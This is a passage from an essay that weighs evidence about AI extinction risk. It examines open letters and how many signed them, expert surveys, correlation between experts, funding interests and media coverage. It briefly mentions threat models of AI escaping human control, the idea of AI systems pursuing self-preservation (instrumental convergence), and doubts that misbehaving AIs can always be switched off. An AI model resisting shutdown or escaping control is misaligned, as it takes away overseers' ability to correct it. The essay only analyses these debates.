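| Pause letter | Labs are racing to build AI that nobody can reliably control | Stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | 31,810; anyone could sign |
| Sentence on extinction | AI poses a risk of extinction | Make reducing the risk a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war | AI scientists, company heads and other prominent people |
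| Statement on Superintelligence | A preamble mentions fears ranging from job losses to extinction | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it | 134,015; anyone could sign |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Automated AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results | US support for developing tools to slow AI if necessary | 1,324 AI company employees by 2 August 2026 |

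Industry leaders seem to have cared more about what a statement asked for than about how alarming it was. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for an immediate halt, with a government moratorium if the labs didn't agree to one quickly. Yoshua Bengio and other leading researchers signed, but according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, leaders of AI companies didn't, apart from Elon Musk. Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, earlier that month. Two months later, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the far more frightening sentence in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which didn't oblige them to do anything differently. By contrast, the biologists behind the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA asked for a halt to experiments that some of them wanted to do themselves.

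The sentence on extinction also gives no probability. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 50% could reasonably sign it, and so could someone who puts it at 0.1%, since a 0.1% chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of eight million. The list of signatories therefore can't confirm or contradict a survey median of 5%.

The organisers checked identities with varying success. The pause letter spread on social media before its planned release, and pranksters added the names of people who had never seen it. Yann LeCun was among those who had to deny signing. The Future of Life Institute admitted in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that some names were false and said it had improved its process. After an email check and filters for spam and duplicates, its staff now review each name before publication. The institute marks a signature as "verified"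 only if it has contacted the person directly or found a public declaration.

The Center for AI Safety also verified email addresses, but it published only the names of sufficiently prominent signatories, because the organisers thought this would give the statement more authority. It probably did, but it also means the list can't show what ordinary researchers thought.

An unusually mixed group signed the Future of Life Institute's proposal to ban AI superintelligence. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that it launched on 22 October 2025, although the institute's website gives other dates. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counted over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. The institute's page for the *Statement on Superintelligence* gives 71,390, including 5,000 names from a petition by another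 group, Ekō, while another part of its website gives 134,015. None of these totals shows how many signatories know anything about AI. The famous names include Stephen Fry and a retired admiral, so the organisers clearly wanted to show breadth rather than expertise.

### A request for brakes

News reports often made *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) sound more radical than it was. In it, employees of leading AI companies write that these companies may be close to automating AI research, and that competition prevents any one company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to set the pace deliberately. A CNN report, ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), said that they had urged the government to slow AI development. They had actually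 asked it to make slowing down possible later, as Stan (2026) explains in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause".

The list had 1,134 signatories on the first day, 28 July. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy posted that evening on the code-sharing site GitHub, divides them into 867 named people and 267 anonymous ones. The total reached 1,224 the next day and 1,324 by 2 August, when *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) summarised the summer's statements. Outsiders can look up the named signatories but have to trust the organisers about the anonymous ones.

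Many of the signatories were very senior. They included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and four of his co-founders. The chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta's AI division and Thinking Machines also signed, as did Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer and Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist. The best reason to take the statement seriously is that these people see unreleased models and internal research results that no academic survey respondent has seen.

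### What the signatories meant

Most people who sign an open letter did not help write it. The Future of Life Institute's staff wrote the pause letter after consulting Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several organisations. Everyone else could only choose whether to sign the finished text.

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, contacted the letter's first hundred signatories to ask why they had signed, and published the answers in *Why They're Worried* (2023). Relatively few of those who responded thought AI was an imminent threat to humanity, and many didn't expect a six-month pause to happen or to achieve much if it did. A more common worry was that competition was making companies release products too fast. Many had signed to get the public and governments to pay attention. Those who responded may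 not be typical of the rest, but their answers are enough to show that the 31,810 signatures can't all be counted as support for everything in the letter.

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* differed just as widely. Seventy of the first 1,134 left public comments, which akrolsmir also copied. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity had to coordinate a slowdown to survive. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought the world might soon need an indefinite ban on AI development. But Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't believe the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that a badly designed attempt to control the pace could do more harm than good, but he signed because he thought a plan prepared in advance would be better than one improvised in a crisis. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wrote that slowing down meant directing more research and development towards safety,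 not doing less of it.

Organisers can get this range of people to sign one letter only by choosing words that all of them can accept. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, admires the drafting for that reason and thinks a more explicit letter would have lost important signatories. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quoted in the same post, calls the wording "softpedaling". He picks out the phrase "address emerging risks", which a reader could take to mean models that hack other companies, while a signatory might mean machines that replace humanity.

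Both have a point, since they want different things from the letter. The wording helped build a coalition, but it loses most of the information about what people support. Suppose that out of 1,000 employees, 600 would sign a request for the option to slow down, 200 would sign a demand to slow down now, and 50 would sign a call for a ban. Circulating only the mildest text would collect 600 names without showing how many employees support the stronger demands. Circulating all three would be more informative, but campaigners have little reason to publish the two shorter lists.

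Signatories can disagree with the organisers about what a text means. In the press release for the superintelligence statement, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that "experts want to ban it", but Russell, who had signed the statement, said that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

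Tegmark also said that 95% of Americans didn't want a race to superintelligence. In the institute's poll, 5% supported the existing, unregulated development of AI, and he apparently counted everybody else as opposed to a race. A large majority in the same poll, 64%, thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe, which is much closer to what the statement proposes.

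### What share of the staff signed?

Employee letters have one advantage over letters that anyone can sign, which is that people can estimate how many employees there are. The AI researcher Andrew Trask did this on the evening of 28 July, using the number of people who gave each company as their employer on the professional networking site LinkedIn. thezvi reproduces Trask's figures for Anthropic and OpenAI:

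| Company | Signatures | Staff according to LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |

LinkedIn gives only a rough estimate of a company's size, because some employees have no profile and some former employees and contractors still list the company. The share of Anthropic staff who signed would be about 14% if the company had 4,000 staff and about 8% if it had 7,000. Trask counted signatures by searching the web page for each company's name, which may have picked up a few mentions in job titles and comments. With akrolsmir's counts of 533 and 330, the shares would be 9.6% and 3.2%, so these possible miscounts hardly matter compared with the uncertainty about staff numbers.

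Trask also calculated that 1.9% of staff at Google and Google DeepMind had signed, based on 199 signatures and 10,219 staff. This estimate is much less reliable because Google as a whole employs many times that number of people, and some signatories work in other parts of the company, such as its cloud business.

The denominator includes people with no special knowledge of AI, such as recruiters and salespeople, a few of whom signed. If a third of Anthropic's staff did technical work on AI and supplied four fifths of its signatures, then about 437 of 1,856 technical staff signed, or 24%. Those proportions are invented, but they show how much the share of specialists who signed could differ from the share of all staff.

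Even a perfect count of signatures would give only a minimum level of support. About nine in ten Anthropic employees didn't sign, although their chief executive had signed and the company had endorsed the statement. They didn't necessarily oppose it, since some were probably on holiday and others may dislike petitions. thezvi suspects that the organisers concentrated on senior people, and nobody has published the number they invited. Unlike a survey with a low response rate, a letter records nobody who disagrees, so from the signatures alone, true support at Anthropic could be anywhere from about 10% to 100%.

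### Thirty thousand names against climate policy

The Oregon petition is the standard example used to warn against counting signatures. In 1998 the Oregon Institute of Science and Medicine, a small private organisation, began asking American scientists to oppose the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gases. The petition stated that there was no convincing evidence that these gases would cause catastrophic warming. It eventually gathered 31,487 names.

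Anyone with a bachelor's degree in science could sign the petition, including doctors and engineers. By the organisers' count, 9,029 signatories had doctorates, but only 39 were climatologists, about one in 800 of all signatories. Skeptical Science, the website behind the 97% figure for climate papers, calculated that about 10.6 million people had earned a qualifying degree in the United States since 1970, so about 0.3% of those eligible signed.

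Scientific American took a sample of 30 from the petition's roughly 1,400 signatories who claimed a doctorate in a climate-related science, and identified 26 of them. Of those, 11 still agreed with the petition, six said they wouldn't sign it again, three didn't remember it, five didn't reply and one had died. The sample is tiny, but fewer than half of the 26 confirmed that they agreed with the petition.

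The pause letter has 31,810 signatures, almost exactly as many as the Oregon petition. If that total proved that experts fear AI, the Oregon total would also prove that scientists doubt climate change. The pause letter did have far better support from leading specialists in its subject, which can be seen from who signed rather than from the total. *Pacing the Frontier* has less than a twentieth as many signatures as either, but its signatories all work for companies in the field they are warning about, so it is much better evidence of concern among people who know the technology.

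### The replies

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* was the first paper cited in the pause letter, as evidence of AI's "profound risks". Its four listed authors, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, published a response within days. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as labelling synthetic media, but thought fearmongering about imaginary future minds overshadowed these proposals. In their view, the harms that mattered were already happening, as companies exploited workers and took people's data, and a few firms gained too much power. They wanted regulators to make companies disclose how they built their systems and answer for the results.

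The Future of Life Institute replied that it cared about present harms too, and that the two concerns were compatible. The letter mentions propaganda and lost jobs. But this doesn't quite answer the objection, because politicians have limited time, and a warning about extinction could crowd out one about hiring software even if the people giving it cared about both.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested part of this claim in experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Participants who read headlines about existential risk from AI became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence that such headlines don't distract the public, but the experiments can't show whether warnings divert research money or parliamentary time.

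Companies that see danger in too few people controlling AI gave a different reply in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, published on 24 July 2026, four days before *Pacing the Frontier*. A model's *weights* are the numbers it has learned in training, and if they are open, anyone can download and alter the model. According to Willison, Microsoft led the effort and 235 companies signed, including Nvidia and Amazon, with OpenAI joining later.

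These companies argued that closed models aren't automatically safe, since intruders can steal them and they can fail in ways outsiders can't see. They also argued that relying on a few closed providers creates single points of failure, and that many independent researchers can look for flaws in an open model. The main counterargument, as Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) explains, is that nobody can monitor or recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. This became a practical worry that month, when the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 matched the leading closed models.

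Anthropic didn't sign the open-weights letter. Three days later, Amodei wrote in a separate published position that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, but he called for mandatory safety tests and a crackdown on large-scale *distillation* (training one model on another's outputs). The letter's signatories had defended distillation as a normal technique.

Each company's position suits its business. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, while Anthropic sells access to closed models and loses customers if competitors can copy them cheaply. This doesn't make either company wrong, but it means the 235 corporate signatures shouldn't be counted as expert opinions. A company's signature also doesn't show whether its staff disagree. OpenAI backed both letters within days, without much contradiction, because a company can favour open models now and still want a way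 to slow down the most advanced ones later.

### Who is free to sign

An employer's position can encourage employees to sign a letter as well as deter them. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the language of *Pacing the Frontier*, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Engineers at Anthropic who signed were agreeing with their chief executive. Those at Meta had less encouragement, since the company declined to comment and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay the same day in favour of spreading powerful AI widely. Each of the 62 signatures from Meta may therefore be stronger evidence of conviction than each of the 533 from Anthropic, although Meta's chief scientist also signed.

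Financial interests could bias employees in either direction. Many own shares in their companies and could lose a lot of money if development slowed, so a warning from them goes against their interest. But rules on the most advanced AI might protect today's leading companies from new competitors. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI described signing as "a bit of a conflicted endorsement" because of worries about *regulatory capture*, in which an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage.

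Employees seem more reluctant to give their names when challenging their own managers. About 24% of the first-day signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* were anonymous. In an earlier letter, Google and OpenAI staff urged their companies to refuse the Pentagon's demands to use AI for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous killing. Roughly half of the more than 450 signatories withheld their names, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in solidarity with Anthropic*. The two letters differed in other ways, including the mix of companies, so fear of managers may not explain the whole gap.

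Confidentiality agreements can also keep people quiet. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), thirteen current and former employees of AI companies complained that such agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies responsible. They added that whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal acts, while many of the risks they worried about weren't yet regulated. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

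Employees who think they could lose their jobs for speaking up are also less likely to sign. A short list of signatories from a company is therefore poor evidence that its staff aren't worried.

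## Is the alarm specialist judgement or an amplified minority?

Critics of warnings about AI often say that a small group has passed off its views as those of a whole profession. A journalist introducing interviews with several members of the group, in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, also calls them a "small but influential community". A small group can be right, as Rowland and Molina were about ozone, but a reader who can't follow the technical arguments has to judge the people making them. It helps to ask whether they specialise in the danger, whether they reached their views independently, what they stand to gain, and whether news outlets give them more space than their support among researchers justifies.

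### Builders and safety researchers

People who build AI and people who study how it could fail are experts in different subjects. With leaded petrol and recombinant DNA, specialists in the hazard judged the risk better than specialists in the technology. But the hazard specialists could study known poisons and germs, while nobody has observed an AI takeover, so AI safety researchers have much less to base their expertise on.

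Severin Field's 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, compares the two groups. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 (about 10%) replied. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry, and only 9%, about ten people, were AI safety researchers. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.

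| Statement | Share agreeing | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

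The paper's abstract gives 78% for the first statement. If every respondent rated the first two statements, at least 20% agreed with both, since 77% and 43% add up to 120%. The two views are compatible, because a researcher who puts the risk at 2% but keeps reading that it is 20% could think it overstated and still want colleagues to work on it.

The least concerned respondents also knew the least about AI safety. Field's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to adopt the same intermediate aims, such as self-preservation. In the detailed results, 21% knew the idea well or fairly well, while 63% had at most heard of it. So about 37% knew at least a little about it, and the share who had heard of it was presumably higher.

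The link between knowledge and concern is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers (0.23 squared). The ten or so safety researchers knew these ideas better and were far more worried than everyone else, so they could have produced much of that correlation by themselves. Field recruited most of them through the research fellowship that also funded the survey.

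Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research rather than disagreement with it. If so, teaching sceptics the arguments should make them more concerned. Field gave each respondent one of four short readings: three warnings about technology and an ordinary news article about AI. The readings produced no significant change in respondents' views, but only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per reading, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Unfamiliarity can't explain the scepticism of the forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 debate, however, because they barely changed their estimates after weeks of study.

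The opposite explanation, that worried people choose to study the danger, must be at least partly true, because few people would take a job preventing something they think impossible. Neither explanation fits Geoffrey Hinton or Yoshua Bengio very well, since new AI models alarmed them more than anything they had read about safety.

The value of either kind of expertise also depends on what the experts disagree about. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's interview podcast. They compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones and found that the two sides disagreed mostly about forecasts and about cause and effect, and rarely about current facts. For example, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain, agree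 about the current state of the technology but disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Machine-learning researchers know today's systems best, but that knowledge settles little of this dispute, and nobody can yet check the answers of the safety researchers who specialise in the disputed questions.

### Counting independent opinions

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use to choose between two experts who contradict each other: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records. Goldman thinks track records may be the best. In 2000 few people could check a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but anybody there on the day will be able to. Nobody will ever be able to confirm a forecast of extinction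 this way, so the novice has to rely more on the other four kinds of evidence. A later paper, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, questions whether novices can solve the problem by such means at all.

Goldman shows that counting the experts who agree, though easy for a novice, can mislead. If an expert would warn of a danger in 80% of the cases where it was real and 20% of those where it wasn't, a warning should multiply the odds that the danger is real by 80/20, or four. A second expert who always repeats the first would repeat that warning whether or not the danger was real, so the second warning multiplies the odds by 100/100, or one, and adds no evidence. The same is true of someone who repeats the first expert only 40% of the time, as long as that rate doesn't depend on whether the danger is real.

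A second, equally reliable expert who reached the same conclusion independently would multiply the odds by four again, for a combined factor of sixteen. Many real experts are only partly independent. One might hear the first expert's reasons, look for flaws, and agree 90% of the time when the danger is real and 60% of the time when it isn't. That expert's agreement would multiply the odds by 1.5.

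A simple formula extends this idea to a crowd. Suppose *n* experts each make an estimate, and the errors all have the same variance, *v*, a measure of how widely they spread. Let *r* be the average correlation between two experts' errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The variance of the experts' average is then:

v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

For *m* independent experts it would be v/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts that the crowd is worth:

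m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the average correlation *r* between experts' opinions is 0.1, 1,000 experts are equivalent to 1,000/100.9, or about 10, independent experts. A hundred of them would be equivalent to 9.2, so the other 900 add less than one independent opinion. However many experts join, the group can never be equivalent to more than 1/*r* independent experts. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) also derives this limit.

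A correlation of 0.1 is low for experts. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* cites measured correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. In another study, 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine used the same five pieces of information to forecast the number of pages it would sell. Their average correlation was 0.6. Under the formula, which Broomell and Budescu credit to Clemen and Winkler's 1985 paper *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, they would be equivalent to about 1.6 independent forecasters. These figures may exaggerate the problem, because experts' judgements also correlate when they are all correct.

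*The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) explains that the formula applies to averages and that a majority vote can do much better. Suppose 1,000 voters are each right 60% of the time. On one question in ten they all copy a single voter, and on the rest they decide independently. The correlation between any two voters is 0.1, yet the majority is right 96% of the time, because it is almost always right when they decide independently. Ten independent voters, breaking ties with a coin, would be right only about 73% of the time. So a large majority can be good evidence despite some copying. But extinction from AI is a single question, and an onlooker can't easily tell whether it is one on which everybody copied.

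Both sides of the AI debate have shared influences, such as effective altruism among the alarmed and a close-knit forecasting community among the sceptics. If opinions within each group had an average correlation of 0.3, a figure chosen only for illustration, the 59 AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 would be equivalent to about 3.2 independent experts, and so would the 89 superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. The superforecasters as a group underestimated AI's progress on several different tests, as one would expect if they shared a mistaken assumption.

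An expert who has publicly changed sides is usually more informative than another supporter, because the change suggests the expert wasn't just following old allies. Hinton and Bengio have both done this, but they are longtime colleagues who reacted to the same AI models, so their changes of mind aren't fully independent evidence.

### Who stands to gain

Goldman notes that a novice can often learn about an expert's interests more easily than other things about the expert. He cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The companies may have funded more promising drugs, but a gap that large is a good reason to check who funded a study.

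Donors who worry about AI pay for much of the research on its dangers. Open Philanthropy, which helped fund ESPAI, has been one of the largest. Donors can influence a field without dictating results, because a researcher who decides the danger is negligible has little reason to seek another grant to study it. Those who stay are mostly people who still think the danger is serious. The AI industry, which has far more money, selects in the opposite direction, since engineers who decide the work is too dangerous may leave.

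AI companies might also profit from frightening people. An editorial in Nature argued that talk of an all-powerful AI encourages investment, drives countries to compete, weakens the case for regulation and lets executives dominate the discussion. It is plausible that such talk attracts investment, since a technology that could end the world must be powerful. The claim about regulation is weaker, because people who warn of extinction usually ask for more of it. Established companies could still benefit from rules that keep out competitors.

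This suspicion became a public argument in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, head of Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10% and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, many people saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible blunder or deliberate "fear marketing".

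Marketing seems the less likely explanation. Investors may like to hear that a product is powerful, but probably not that its maker doesn't know how to control it. Coxon also gave up a job at a company that was about to sell shares. This is good evidence that the two meant what they wrote, but it isn't evidence that 10% is a good estimate.

Other companies would lose money if governments restricted AI, and industries have long paid to create doubt. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, describes how American tobacco companies funded research and publicity that made the link between smoking and cancer look unsettled long after the evidence was strong. An executive at one of them wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product". A few physicists who helped the industry or its allies went on to dispute acid rain, ozone damage and global warming. One of them, Frederick Seitz,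 had overseen a research programme for a tobacco company and later wrote a letter that accompanied the Oregon petition against climate policy.

An industry can use doubt to delay regulation without showing that its product is safe, as the makers of leaded petrol did with Robert Kehoe's help. But AI differs from tobacco in two ways. The heads of several leading AI companies have signed a statement that AI could cause extinction, whereas tobacco companies publicly denied the danger of their product. And people who doubt that AI will cause extinction are disputing a forecast, while those who doubted the danger of smoking in the 1960s had to explain away many deaths. A company could still exploit this genuine uncertainty to resist safety rules, so it is worth checking who pays the most prominent sceptics as well as the most prominent alarmists.

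*Threat inflation*, the opposite of manufactured doubt, occurs when influential people create more concern about a threat than a disinterested analysis would justify. Thierer (2013) applies the term to fears about the internet in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*. Accusing somebody of threat inflation requires a disinterested analysis for comparison, which may not exist. In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero (2016) asks what a novice should think when all the experts may have interests of their own.

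The people with the least at stake also gave very different estimates. Superforecasters don't generally make a living from AI or from warning about it, and their median was 0.38%. The ESPAI respondents who had given the subject little thought had no campaign to promote, and their median was 5%. The two groups answered different questions, and most AI researchers have some stake in the technology, but the gap suggests that people would disagree widely about AI even if nobody stood to gain from an answer.

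### How much coverage extinction gets

*The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, which argues against strict regulation, complains that existential risk "gets most of the attention" while other risks get too little. Counts of news articles don't support this. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected articles about AI published in English in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They then used a language model to find and sort the harms in each. Of the articles, 16,312 reported at least one harm:

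| Type of harm | Share of articles reporting harms |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as discrimination and loss of privacy | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as sexual or violent material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because an article can report several harms. Existential risk appeared in about 1,180 articles, less than 3% of the 42,853 articles about AI in the sample. Right-leaning outlets mentioned it in 9.1% of articles, compared with 6.8% for left-leaning outlets.

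The method was rough because the team could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles on its list, largely due to paywalls, and the language model put some harms in the wrong category. It also counted an article that mentioned extinction in one sentence the same as one devoted to it. The results also depend on the choice of categories. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, used a different scheme for six countries and found that 20% of American articles on AI's harms covered "AI system safety, failures and limitations". That category includes loss of control as well as ordinary unreliability, so the figure doesn't show that a fifth of the articles were about extinction.

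*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that after ChatGPT appeared, the share of articles with language about danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and language of warning became up to three times as common. But this language could refer to any danger, including cheating in schools. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found that journalists were largely positive about AI and wrote about it mainly in economic terms.

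Whether 7% of coverage is too much depends on which survey result it is compared with. In the UCL survey, only 3% of answers named existential risk as the researcher's greatest worry, so by that measure extinction got more than twice its share of coverage. But 38% of ESPAI's respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, and by that measure it got less than a fifth of its share. Neither comparison is quite fair, because an article can cover several harms at length, while the UCL survey asked for just one worry.

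These counts stop in October 2024, and public attention has changed quickly since. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, March 2026) described a public that had moved on to using AI for work and planning birthday parties. In April, *Nature* ran a feature headed "AI doom warnings are getting louder. Are they realistic?" By September, Coxon's resignation post alone had more than 110 million views, which a count of newspaper articles would not include.

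Reporters covering the September argument often listed famous people's estimates of the risk. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* gives 99.99% for Yampolskiy, about 20% for Elon Musk, 10% to 25% for Dario Amodei and 10% to 20% for Hinton. Of those listed, only LeCun thought the danger very small, calling it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Several of these estimates cover catastrophes other than extinction. A reader who saw only this list might conclude that AI experts typically put the risk at around 20%, when the typical answer in ESPAI was 5%. Hinton himself told CNN that anybody who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

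### Two meanings of "minority"

Few AI researchers name extinction as their main worry, so in that sense the alarmed are a minority. Even combined, all the worries about very powerful AI in the UCL survey made up only about 10% of answers.

If the same person instead means that few researchers think extinction is a real possibility, the evidence is against this. In ESPAI, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Even if worried researchers were 1.6 times as likely to reply as the rest, the true share would be about 46%, and others would have given a smaller but nonzero chance. Field's 77% is also evidence against the claim, though from a much smaller sample.

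The description "amplified minority" better fits the stronger claim that extinction is likely or could come soon. Hubinger's estimate of over 10% within a decade reached an enormous audience and is far above the typical researcher's estimate, which had no deadline. People with such views have often studied the danger more closely than other AI researchers, so their reasons deserve consideration. But they are few, many of them share employers and influences, and nobody can check their estimates of extinction against a track record. The objection that they are self-interested is weaker, because many of them are warning against the industry that pays them.
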